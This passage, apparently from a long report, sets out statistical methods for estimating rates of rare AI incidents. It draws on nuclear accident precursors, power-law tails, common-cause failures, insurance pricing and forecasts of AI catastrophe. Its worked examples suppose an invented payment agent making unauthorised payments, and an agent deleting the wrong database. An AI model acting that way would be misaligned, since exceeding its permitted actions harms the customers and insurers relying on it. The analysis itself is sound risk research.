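| 0 | 0.008 to 0.030 | 4 |
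| 0.5 | 0.005 to 0.049 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.002 to 0.12 | 58 |

The six incidents favour τ = 0 over τ = 1 by only about 3 to 1. An analyst who initially thought τ = 1 was three times as likely as τ = 0 would end up undecided. The width of the interval therefore depends mostly on the analyst's prior beliefs about τ.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they combine a few small trials. In an example with two trials, *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) found that the posterior for the variation between trials was very similar to the prior. Many researchers respond by assuming no variation, which is complete pooling. Ren, Oakley and Stevens (2017), in *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity*, argue that a shortage of trials is a bad reason for that assumption. They instead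 ask experts to judge how widely treatment effects range, and use the answers to set a prior for the variation.

Experts can be asked the same question about AI systems. If they think that a system at the 95th percentile of the group has five times the rate of one at the 5th, then τ is ln 5 / 3.29, or about 0.5. The resulting interval is wide, but readers can see which assumptions make it wide and dispute them.

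### Borrowing from smaller incidents

Smaller incidents are more common, so an analyst may try to estimate the rate of severe ones from them. In many fields, the number of events above size s falls roughly as a power of s:

N(s) = N(s₀) · (s/s₀)^(−a)

A small a means a heavy tail, in which very large events are relatively common. Suppose a group of systems has had 100 incidents that each cost more than $1 million. The formula gives these expected numbers of larger incidents over the same exposure:

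| a | Above $100 million | Above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |

The three values of a give estimates that differ by a factor of 16 at $100 million and about 250 at $10 billion. To estimate a, the analyst divides the number of incidents by the sum of ln(sᵢ/s₀) over all incidents. The standard error is about a/√n, so with 100 incidents and an estimate of 1, the 95% range for a is 0.8 to 1.2. That implies between 0.4 and 2.5 expected incidents above $100 million. Counting only the large incidents would give a much wider range, because observing one is compatible with an expected number from 0.03 to 5.6. Including smaller incidents therefore makes the estimate much more precise, provided the power law also holds for the largest incidents.

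Uncertainty about a also raises the expected number of disasters. If a is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.3, the average number above $100 million is 2.1, about twice the number for a = 1. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) argues that estimates from samples usually make tails look thinner than they are, and recommends limiting the possible loss instead of trying to calculate it. For example, a hard spending limit would cap the direct losses from an agent that makes payments. According to *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024), equally rare events take more data to estimate when the tail is heavy than when it is light.

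Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this kind of extrapolation to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They wanted to know how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 had been, so they removed it from the data and then repeated three steps many times:

1. Draw a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats.
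2. Choose the size above which a simple curve fits, and fit the curve to the attacks above it.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail would kill as many people as the 2001 attack.

For attacks with at least ten deaths, a was about 1.4, so each had roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of killing 3,000 people. The estimated chance of at least one such attack over the 40 years was between 11% and 35%. Part of that range comes from the choice of curve. A power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential all fitted the data well, and a statistical test couldn't choose between them, but they can give different probabilities where there are no data. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), Clauset and Woodard replied to critics that the surest way to reduce the uncertainty is to find out what produces the pattern and test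 that explanation.

### When large incidents have different causes

Nuclear accidents show how the extrapolation can fail. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities and converted the harm to dollars, counting each death as $6 million. The value of a was about 0.55 for accidents after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, so about eight in 100 such accidents would cost more than $2 billion. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174.

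Even this very heavy tail predicted too few of the largest radiation releases. Wheatley and colleagues used a scale on which each step means ten times as much radiation, and found that releases between 2 and 5 followed a power law. By that fit, about one of the 15 releases above 3.5 should have exceeded 7, but four did: Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. None fell between 5 and 7. They suggest that beyond a certain point an accident becomes uncontrollable as one failure sets off others. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concluded that the largest nuclear accidents are outliers. The evidence is suggestive, but 15 releases is a small sample, and the test for a separate group of disasters gave p = 0.04.

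Small accidents can also become less costly while large ones do not. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the distribution became heavier. Wheatley and colleagues think the reforms after Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They also mention the possibility that operators began to report more of the small accidents.

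An AI agent might lose small sums by misreading invoices and a very large sum only if an attacker stole its payment credentials. An analyst could learn almost nothing about the likelihood of such a theft from a thousand misread invoices. Before extrapolating from small losses to large ones, the analyst should therefore sort the incidents by cause and check that the larger ones in the record have the same causes as the smaller ones.

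AI records are also hard to fit to a power law because the formula needs sizes whose ratios are meaningful, such as dollars or deaths, and the records rarely give them. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* treats the severity scores in MIT's tracker as ordinal, meaning that level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a severe incident if the remaining safeguards had failed. The American nuclear industry has used near misses to estimate the rate of severe accidents since 1979. The programme began when analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports that plants had filed from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 *precursors*, events that might have led to severe damage to a reactor's core (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

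For most precursors, the analysts used standard event trees, which are diagrams of what can happen after a particular failure. They drew up new trees only for events that the standard ones did not cover. Suppose a plant lost its main supply of cooling water, and damage would have followed only if the backup supply failed (1 in 100) and the operators then failed to restore either one (1 in 10). The event counts as one-thousandth of an accident. The estimated accident rate is the sum of these fractions divided by the exposure:

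λ ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

The estimated rate of severe accidents was 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, and 0.16 per 1,000 for 1980 and 1981, based on 58 precursors in those two years. Sattison reports that analysts attributed the fall to more reliable systems, extra protection and less coupling between failures.

The later estimate looks reasonable in hindsight. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage accidents worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or 0.2 to 0.5 per 1,000. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers American reactors in two years, while the count covers reactors worldwide over decades. By contrast, the paper found that conventional safety analyses, which calculate risk from imagined failures, had underestimated the frequency of nuclear events costing over $1 billion by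 a factor of about 100.

Near misses can also give a specific warning. In 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stuck open, and the operator took about 25 minutes to notice and shut off the leak, according to the precursor record *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. *Root Causes of the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the American Nuclear Society, describes a relief valve sticking open at that plant two years later. This time the core was badly damaged. An analyst who counted only severe accidents would have left out the Davis-Besse event.

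Even when near misses are counted, a risk estimate can depend on very few events. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. If those two are about equally serious, removing one would cut the estimate by about a third. Trends are also hard to identify. Sattison warns against comparing the programme's reports across years, because analysts kept changing the models and the rules for selecting events.

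Suppose the invented agent's 20 system-years without a severe incident include two unauthorised payments that a final check stopped, and four lesser lapses that each had a 1% chance of ending in a severe incident. If the final check fails one time in ten, these chances add up to 0.24, and the estimated rate is 0.24/20, or 0.012 per system-year. If the check fails one time in three, the rate is 0.035. The developer can measure how often the check fails by testing it, which is far quicker than waiting for severe incidents. The method leaves out any route to a severe incident that nobody has put in a tree, and it needs full reporting of events in which nothing went badly wrong. Nuclear plants have a legal duty to report such events and have resident inspectors, while AI developers mostly have neither.

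### Rates that change

The intervals calculated so far assume a constant rate. If the rate of S5 and S6 was 0.025 in the first half of their exposure and 0.005 in the second, the average would still be 0.015, but a forecast of 0.015 for next year would be three times too high. Three incidents are too few to detect such a change, because even at a constant rate all three would fall in the same half of the exposure one time in four.

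With more data, an analyst can let the rate depend on the date. Wheatley and colleagues used

λ_t = exp(β₀ + β₁ · (t − t₀))

for the yearly rate of nuclear accidents above $20 million. The rate fell steeply from the 1970s until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 and then roughly levelled off. Separate curves for the two periods fitted better than a single one. The researchers put the rate in 2014 at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, and pointed out that an average over the whole period since 1970 would overestimate it.

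Establishing even that much took over 40 years of records from hundreds of reactors. AI systems change faster and have shorter records, so the analyst usually has to assume a trend, as with learning between generations. An interval that reflects this uncertainty would cover several plausible trends and would be wider for forecasts further ahead.

### Incidents that share a cause

The Poisson model also assumes that incidents are independent. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, note that components that follow independent Poisson processes would never fail at the same moment. Real components can fail together, for example because of a shared design flaw, so engineers add separate rates for joint failures.

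Those rates are hard to estimate. Troffaes and colleagues use an example with four identical backup components and 36 recorded failures, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. No failure involved all four, and that is the outcome the backups exist to prevent. The expected share of failures that involve exactly j components is

(nⱼ + s · tⱼ) / (N + s)

where nⱼ is the number of such failures in the record, N is the total, tⱼ is the share the analyst expected beforehand, and s is how many failures' worth of evidence that expectation counts for. Troffaes and colleagues consider values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable. If the analyst expected 0.5% of failures to involve all four components, the estimate is 1 in 7,400 with s = 1 and 1 in 920 with s = 10. The record is the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from how firmly the analyst held the prior belief.

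Installations of one AI model, like identical components, can fail together because they share the same flaws. Suppose the new agent has 100 installations, each with a rate of 0.015 incidents a year, so the expected total is 1.5 a year. If all incidents are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is about four in a million. Now suppose that half of the rate comes from flaws in the underlying model, which surface with a probability of about 1.5% a year and cause an incident in 50 installations at once. The expected total is still 1.5, so an insurer who looked only at the average would see no difference. But the chance of 50 or more incidents in a year is now about 1.5%, while the chance of at least one falls from 78% to 53%.

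Shared flaws also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If the 100 installations run for a year without incident, the 3/T rule gives an upper limit of 0.03 per system-year for independent incidents. For flaws in the model itself, the exposure is one model observed for one year, so the upper limit is three such flaws a year. Adding another thousand installations would not lower that second limit, except where wider use reveals a flaw sooner.

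### Leaving one system out

An analyst can test a method by predicting each system's record from the others, as Ndu did with spacecraft. The usual measure is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the actual count. Scores closer to zero are better, and a method's total is the sum of its scores across all the systems.

Take S4, which had three incidents in 200 system-years. The other systems in its group, S5 and S6, had three in 200, so the group method expects three. The Poisson formula then gives

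P(3) = 3³ · exp(−3) / 3! = 0.224, and ln 0.224 = −1.50

The alternative ignores the groups and uses the overall rate of the other five systems, 5/2,000. The expected number of incidents in S4 is then 0.5, and the probability of exactly three is 0.013, for a score of −4.37.

Over all six systems, the group rates score −6.8 and the overall rate −15.5. Grouping by maturity instead scores −26.7, worse than not grouping at all. Its largest error is for S3, which had one incident against a predicted 13.5. The maturity grouping had a slightly better silhouette, so the test detects a mistake that the clustering measure missed. But these data were made up to separate well on autonomy and coupling, and real systems will rarely separate so clearly.

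The gap of 8.7 between −6.8 and −15.5 may be less decisive than it looks. Its standard error, calculated in the usual way from how much the six differences vary, is about 2.5, but Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) warn in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* that this standard error is often too small. It is unreliable when there are few observations, when the two methods make similar predictions, or when neither model fits the data properly. With six systems, at least the first of these applies.

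A method that gives an outcome zero probability scores minus infinity if the outcome happens, which would outweigh any number of good predictions. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) faced this problem. In May 2008, the month of the Wenchuan earthquake, there were far more earthquakes than in any of the simulations behind the forecast. To get a probability above zero, the study fitted a power law to the top 30% of the simulated counts and extended it. Using the top 10% or 50% instead changed the score, but the probability was extremely small in every case. For incident counts, using the full distribution for the rate instead of a single estimate avoids scores of minus infinity.

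### How many incidents a test needs

Suppose one method predicts every system's rate correctly. A second method is too high by a factor of c for the systems that produce half of the incidents, and too low by the same factor for the rest. For the correct method to lead by 3 points on average, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, the systems need to have had about

N = 6c / (c − 1)²

incidents in total.

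| Factor by which the second method is wrong | Incidents needed on average |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 36 |
| 1.2 | 180 |

To have an 80% chance of a lead that large, an analyst needs about twice as many incidents where the factor is 2 or less. With eight incidents, as in the invented data, a test can usually expose only errors larger than a factor of about 2.3. A modest test can distinguish between estimates as far apart as 0.0036 and 0.015, but it cannot identify fine adjustments, such as the best weight for the group's record. These numbers also depend on the incidents being independent. If 36 incidents stem from four flaws, they provide an amount of evidence closer to that of four independent incidents than 36.

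Checking the intervals also requires many systems. If intervals labelled 90% contain the true count only 70% of the time, there is still a 12% chance that in a test of six systems, all six counts will fall inside their intervals.

If several systems in the test run on the same model or come from the same developer, the analyst should leave them all out together, since otherwise the method can predict one from its near copies. Predicting later systems from earlier ones is also a better test than leaving out systems at random, because that is the analyst's real task. Even then, a good score for systems like S4 to S6 would be weak evidence about an agent with far more autonomy than any of them.

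### A backtest on recorded AI incidents

Forecasting is an established part of incident analysis in other safety-critical fields, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage and mostly concerned with causes and general patterns. A 2025 project did test forecasts of how many incidents the AI Incident Database would record in a year. For each year from 2022 to 2024, it fitted a Poisson regression to the earlier years and predicted the next total:

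| Year | Predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The regression's average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple rule that scaled up the average of the previous three years. But the rule was closer in 2022 and 2023, and the regression had the lower average error only because the rule missed by 55 in 2024, when incidents jumped. All three totals fell within the project's 90% intervals, but the researchers had widened the intervals until they contained all three. Even intervals with only a 50% chance of containing each total would contain all three one time in eight.

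The project tested its predictions against later records, which few others have done for AI incidents. But it predicted the number of recorded incidents, which depends on press coverage and how much the systems are used, as well as on how often they fail. The totals combine trivial and severe incidents, and nobody divided them by exposure, so even a perfect forecast would not give a rate of severe harm.

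## What have such estimates found for AI, and can decisions rest on them?

The invented agent has three fairly similar systems with their own records. Researchers have also applied reference classes to outcomes with no close precedent, such as human extinction caused by AI, and insurers have to price coverage for ordinary AI failures using very few past claims.

### Reference classes for human extinction

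In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for past cases that could suggest how likely AI that surpasses humans is to cause human extinction by 2070. He collected dozens of measures and sorted them into broad classes. Five of these give a chance of extinction or of serious failure:

| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest | Highest | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
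|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species they wipe out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills everybody | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
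| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

He combined the classes in different ways and got estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He also estimated that such an AI would come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's resources, with averages of 16% to 26%.

The choice of average matters a great deal when estimates are far apart. The arithmetic mean of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 is 8.3%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.4%. Freitas-Groff's lowest and highest averages differ by a factor of more than 100, and Mengesha and colleagues would give no number when the spread is that wide.

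The class of earlier inventions shows how much depends on counting. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior for a proportion, so after n inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance per invention is

0.5 / (n + 1)

His highest estimate corresponds to about 7 inventions and his lowest to 81. He got the smaller count by counting whole categories of invention and the larger by counting inventions individually. The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, although both describe the same history, in which humans did not go extinct.

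Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and it contains at least one mistake. The geometric mean for the class of current AI systems is higher than the highest value in the class, which is impossible. That class is also the closest to the AI records an incident analyst would use. To extrapolate from recorded incidents to the death of eight billion people, he fitted several curves to the severity of past incidents, and he describes the fit as poor.

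He chose the classes and their weights by judgement, without scoring systems on attributes or clustering them. The result still helps show which analogy is behind a high or low estimate. Anyone who thinks the risk is well above 5% is probably relying on what humans did to other species, including the large animals that disappeared soon after people arrived.

### Catastrophes since 1500

A broader reference class is all disasters that have killed a large share of humanity. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. With only 11 events, the 90% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.5% a year. Older records are less complete, so the true rate may be higher.

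The estimated chance of an event that kills at least 10% of the population is 0.2% a year. This comes from a power law with an exponent of 1, under which an event with ten times the death toll is ten times rarer. The annual figure implies a chance of about 5% over the 24 years to 2050 and about 14% over the 74 years to 2100.

All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. The class therefore gives no rate for AI, but forecasts about AI can be compared with its total.

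### Forecasts by people and by AI systems

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record of prediction). In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

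Under the Poisson model, 62% over that period corresponds to about 4% a year. Like the MIT panel's figures, this rate is for the whole world, not per system-year.

The survey's threshold also differs from the legal one. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that some laws on the most advanced AI define an incident or risk as critical if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An AI failure that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet the legal threshold but fall far short of the survey's. The chance of a critical incident in the legal sense must therefore be higher than the chance the experts were asked about.

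For disasters that kill more than 10% of the world's population, the experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress in AI. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are the median experts' answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
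| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a disaster on that scale from any cause by 2100. That is almost the same as the 14% implied by the historical rate, but the experts attribute about two-thirds of their 15% to AI. They seem to think that wars, famines and epidemics have become much less likely to kill a tenth of humanity. This could be right, since famines have become rarer, but too little time has passed since the last such disaster to tell.

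The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a new project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, puts such questions to AI systems instead of people. Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, reports that its lowest threshold is a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in damage, and its highest is the death of a tenth of the world's population. The AI forecasts for the top threshold are less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The forecast for catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%, compared with about 5% based on the historical rate.

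AI forecasters have become very good at ordinary questions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. AI forecasters may be weaker on policy questions, such as how much a new rule would reduce AI incidents. That question is conditional, meaning it asks how likely one event is if another happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year before the Metaculus Cup win.

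The Metaculus Cup also has questions that resolve within months, while nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then. AIRO's lower thresholds help because billion-pound losses happen often enough to check some forecasts. Checking small probabilities still takes many questions. If AIRO gave each of 60 independent events a 0.5% chance and none happened, the 3/T rule would exclude only a true chance above 5%.

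Harford suggests that we may learn something about the risk of larger losses from smaller ones, but as with nuclear accidents, this is true only if both have the same causes.

### How insurers price AI

Insurers have an easier task than people who forecast the end of humanity, because most policies last for a year and pay out no more than an agreed limit. The basic calculation is

expected yearly loss = rate · exposure · average cost per incident

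For AI, insurers know little about any of the three. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies the lack of data on the frequency and size of losses as a main obstacle to pricing. It proposes a federal incident database modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Like NASA's system, the database could not be used to estimate rates unless companies had to report all their incidents and usage.

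Insurers usually start with limited cover for a new kind of risk and expand it as claims come in. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that this will not work for advanced AI agents. The length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so claims data describe systems that companies have already replaced. They recommend using test results in place of some of the missing claims, adjusting the price for each system's design and safeguards, and working with AI developers to track how much each customer uses the system. Tracking usage would supply the exposure data that public incident databases lack.

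Suppose an insurer tests the invented agent on 10,000 simulated payments, and the agent sends five to the wrong recipient. The customer plans to make 20,000 payments a year and has a check that catches nine errors in ten. The insurer would expect ten wrong payments a year, one of which would get past the check. If misdirected payments by human staff cost $3,000 on average, the insurer can use that figure for the agent, since the cost of a wrong payment hardly depends on who made it. The expected loss is $3,000 a year.

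No severe incidents occurred in the simulation. With the group's record at a quarter of its weight, the agent's estimated rate is 0.017 severe incidents per system-year. At an average cost of $2 million each, they add about $33,000 a year to the expected loss. Over 90% of that loss therefore comes from severe incidents, a risk the test did not measure.

Insurers can respond to this uncertainty by charging more, covering less or refusing cover. The Actuary's *Insights* notes that premiums may have to be high enough to put off smaller firms, and that insurers hesitate to offer high limits. The companies with the riskiest systems are the most likely to want insurance, so the incident rate among customers may be higher than among similar systems overall.

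Many insurers already carry AI risk without pricing it. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from agents falls under existing cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature controls on autonomous agents. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in convincing other insurers that they need separate AI policies. His co-authors, however, include people from established insurers, universities and AI developers.

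The rate of incidents also differs from the rate of claims. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. Misinformation dominated the incidents, while the lawsuits concentrated on intellectual property. An insurer that estimated its claims from an incident database would therefore prepare for the wrong kind of loss. RAND found that some insurers exclude AI losses, while others amend existing policies, cover AI explicitly or leave it unmentioned.

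RAND also describes five ways in which AI could cause losses to build up across different types of insurance. Trout and colleagues identify one source of such losses: three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, an average of about 27% each. If an insurer has 100 customers spread in the same way, a serious flaw in one company's model could produce 27 claims in a single year. At $2 million each, those claims would cost $54 million, about 16 times the $3.3 million collected in premiums at $33,000 per customer. A better estimate of the average rate would not prevent this. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, government support and a fund shared by AI developers.

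### Is any past case similar enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class can supply a useful probability of human extinction from AI. They republished the essay in October 2026 and consider the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory of how the event comes about, or from personal judgement. Theory works for asteroids because their motion is purely physical, but there is no comparable theory of what an advanced AI would do. Past cases work if they arose from a process similar to the one behind the event being forecast. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents do not resolve the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone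 can build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. That leaves personal judgement, which they think governments should not use to justify burdensome restrictions that many reasonable people oppose.

Freitas-Groff answers a related objection, known as "reference-class tennis", that each side of an argument proposes the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of their rates still indicates a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a given conclusion. The third point is right, but the second is doubtful, because poor analogies can also have a well-defined average. Combining 81 harmless inventions with a list of extinct mammals, for example, produces an average rate without making either class more like AI.

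A government that rejects all such estimates still has to decide how much to spend on prevention. It could base that decision on how bad the outcome would be and how cheaply it could reduce the risk, without claiming to know the probability to within a factor of ten.

None of this rules out estimating rates for smaller incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to existential risk, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. They suggest that using a different past dataset might change the estimated risk of car accidents by 20%, which is good enough for insurers. Using a different reference class changed the invented agent's rate by a factor of four, and Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about 1,700.

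An agent that deletes the wrong database probably does so for much the same reasons as earlier agents did, so the past cases are informative even if the rate is uncertain. They become less informative as the new system differs more from the old ones, or as the severity threshold rises above anything in the record. An analyst could have a sound estimate of the rate of losses above $1 million from a given agent, but no useful estimate for losses above $10 billion.

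The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes the disagreement between forecasters as a sign that they do not know. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites her comparison of two studies. In one, nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In the other, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Hadshar reports that 169 people went through four stages of deliberation in that tournament.

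Wide disagreement shows that most of the forecasters must be badly wrong, but not that all of them are. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. For small incidents, researchers can use later records to determine who was right.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

An expert who gives a probability of 25% may have studied a well-understood risk, or may know almost nothing and have picked a number below one half. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes two ways to express the difference.

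The first is to give two numbers, called *Belief* and *Plausibility*. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because we have seen one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides could also have stars. The gap is due to ignorance, and looking at the hidden sides would close it.

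The second is a *confidence triplet* [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N the certainty that it will not, and I the ignorance that remains. The three add up to one. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An analyst can convert it back to a single probability by ignoring I:

p = C / (C + N)

This gives 1/3 for the die, the same as the share of stars on the sides we have seen. Very different triplets can lead to the same probability. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant, while one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has hardly any evidence either way, but both give 25%. A policymaker should pay for more research only in the second case.

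Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have the same Belief, such as 0.0005, and the sceptics would then differ in having much more evidence against a catastrophe. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the two groups for triplets, but asking would show what they disagree about.

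Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe, and then choose a rule for handling conflict. Dempster's rule drops the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
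|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same reports, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging. It combines probabilities of 15% and 20% into about 17%. The combined Belief can therefore range from 3% to 32%, depending on how the estimates are combined, which the experts do not choose. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that experts may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, because they have had less practice.

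The approach is easier to defend when the analyst can count the evidence. Suppose the reports on S4 to S6 cover 400 system-years and contain six confirmed severe incidents and four with too little detail to classify. The observed rate is then at least 6/400, or 0.015 per system-year, and at most 10/400, or 0.025. Investigating the four unclear reports could narrow that range by up to 0.01. An insurer would still have to pick one number in the range to set a price.

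### Events nobody has imagined

All these methods start with a known type of event. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the main gap in AI risk analysis is that nobody has thought of many possible disasters. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past incidents leaves out the second and third categories.

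Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The teams then repeat the process, moving more events from the unimagined category to the imagined one. The two teams are meant to be independent, presumably because people tend to overrate the likelihood of a story they have written. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to reduce some fears, since a vague threat can prove implausible once someone has to explain each step.

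American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that had never happened, a car bomb with radioactive material in Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction.

The simplest version of the model assumes that disasters follow a Poisson process and that each has a random cost. The expected loss over a period is then the rate times the average cost times the length of the period. A single imagined event can dominate that total. Suppose a scenario team suggests that attackers could steal the invented agent's payment credentials, and underwriters put the chance at one in 1,000 per year and the cost at $100 million. The scenario adds $100,000 to an expected yearly loss of about $33,000 from severe incidents. If the true chance is one in 10,000, it adds only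 $10,000, and the underwriters have no records they could use to determine which estimate is right.

In Carpenter and colleagues' model, adding scenarios gives better estimates than using history alone. That result depends on the underwriters being reasonably accurate, which is the hardest assumption to check.

Incident records can be used to estimate roughly how likely the next incident is to be of a kind not yet recorded. Under a statistical rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, this chance is about equal to the share of recorded incidents that are the only one of their kind. If 10 out of 50 are, the chance is about 20%. The rule assumes that new incidents come from the same process as the old ones, and it does not estimate how severe the new kind will be.

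A correct rate can also have little practical use if nobody knows what form the incidents will take. Harford tells of a computer manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about whether people would use it on mainframes, which the company sold, or on laptops and game consoles.

### Pricing, safety limits and rankings

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on the decision. An insurer setting prices can often survive an expensive twofold error, because it can add a margin, cap each payment and change the price the following year. Suppose an insurer covers 100 installations of the invented agent at $33,000 each, and they have four severe incidents in the first year. The insurer collects $3.3 million and pays out $8 million. The estimated rate then rises from 2/120 to 6/220, or 0.027 per system-year, and the price rises to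 about $55,000. If the installations fail independently, a few years of claims will correct a bad initial estimate.

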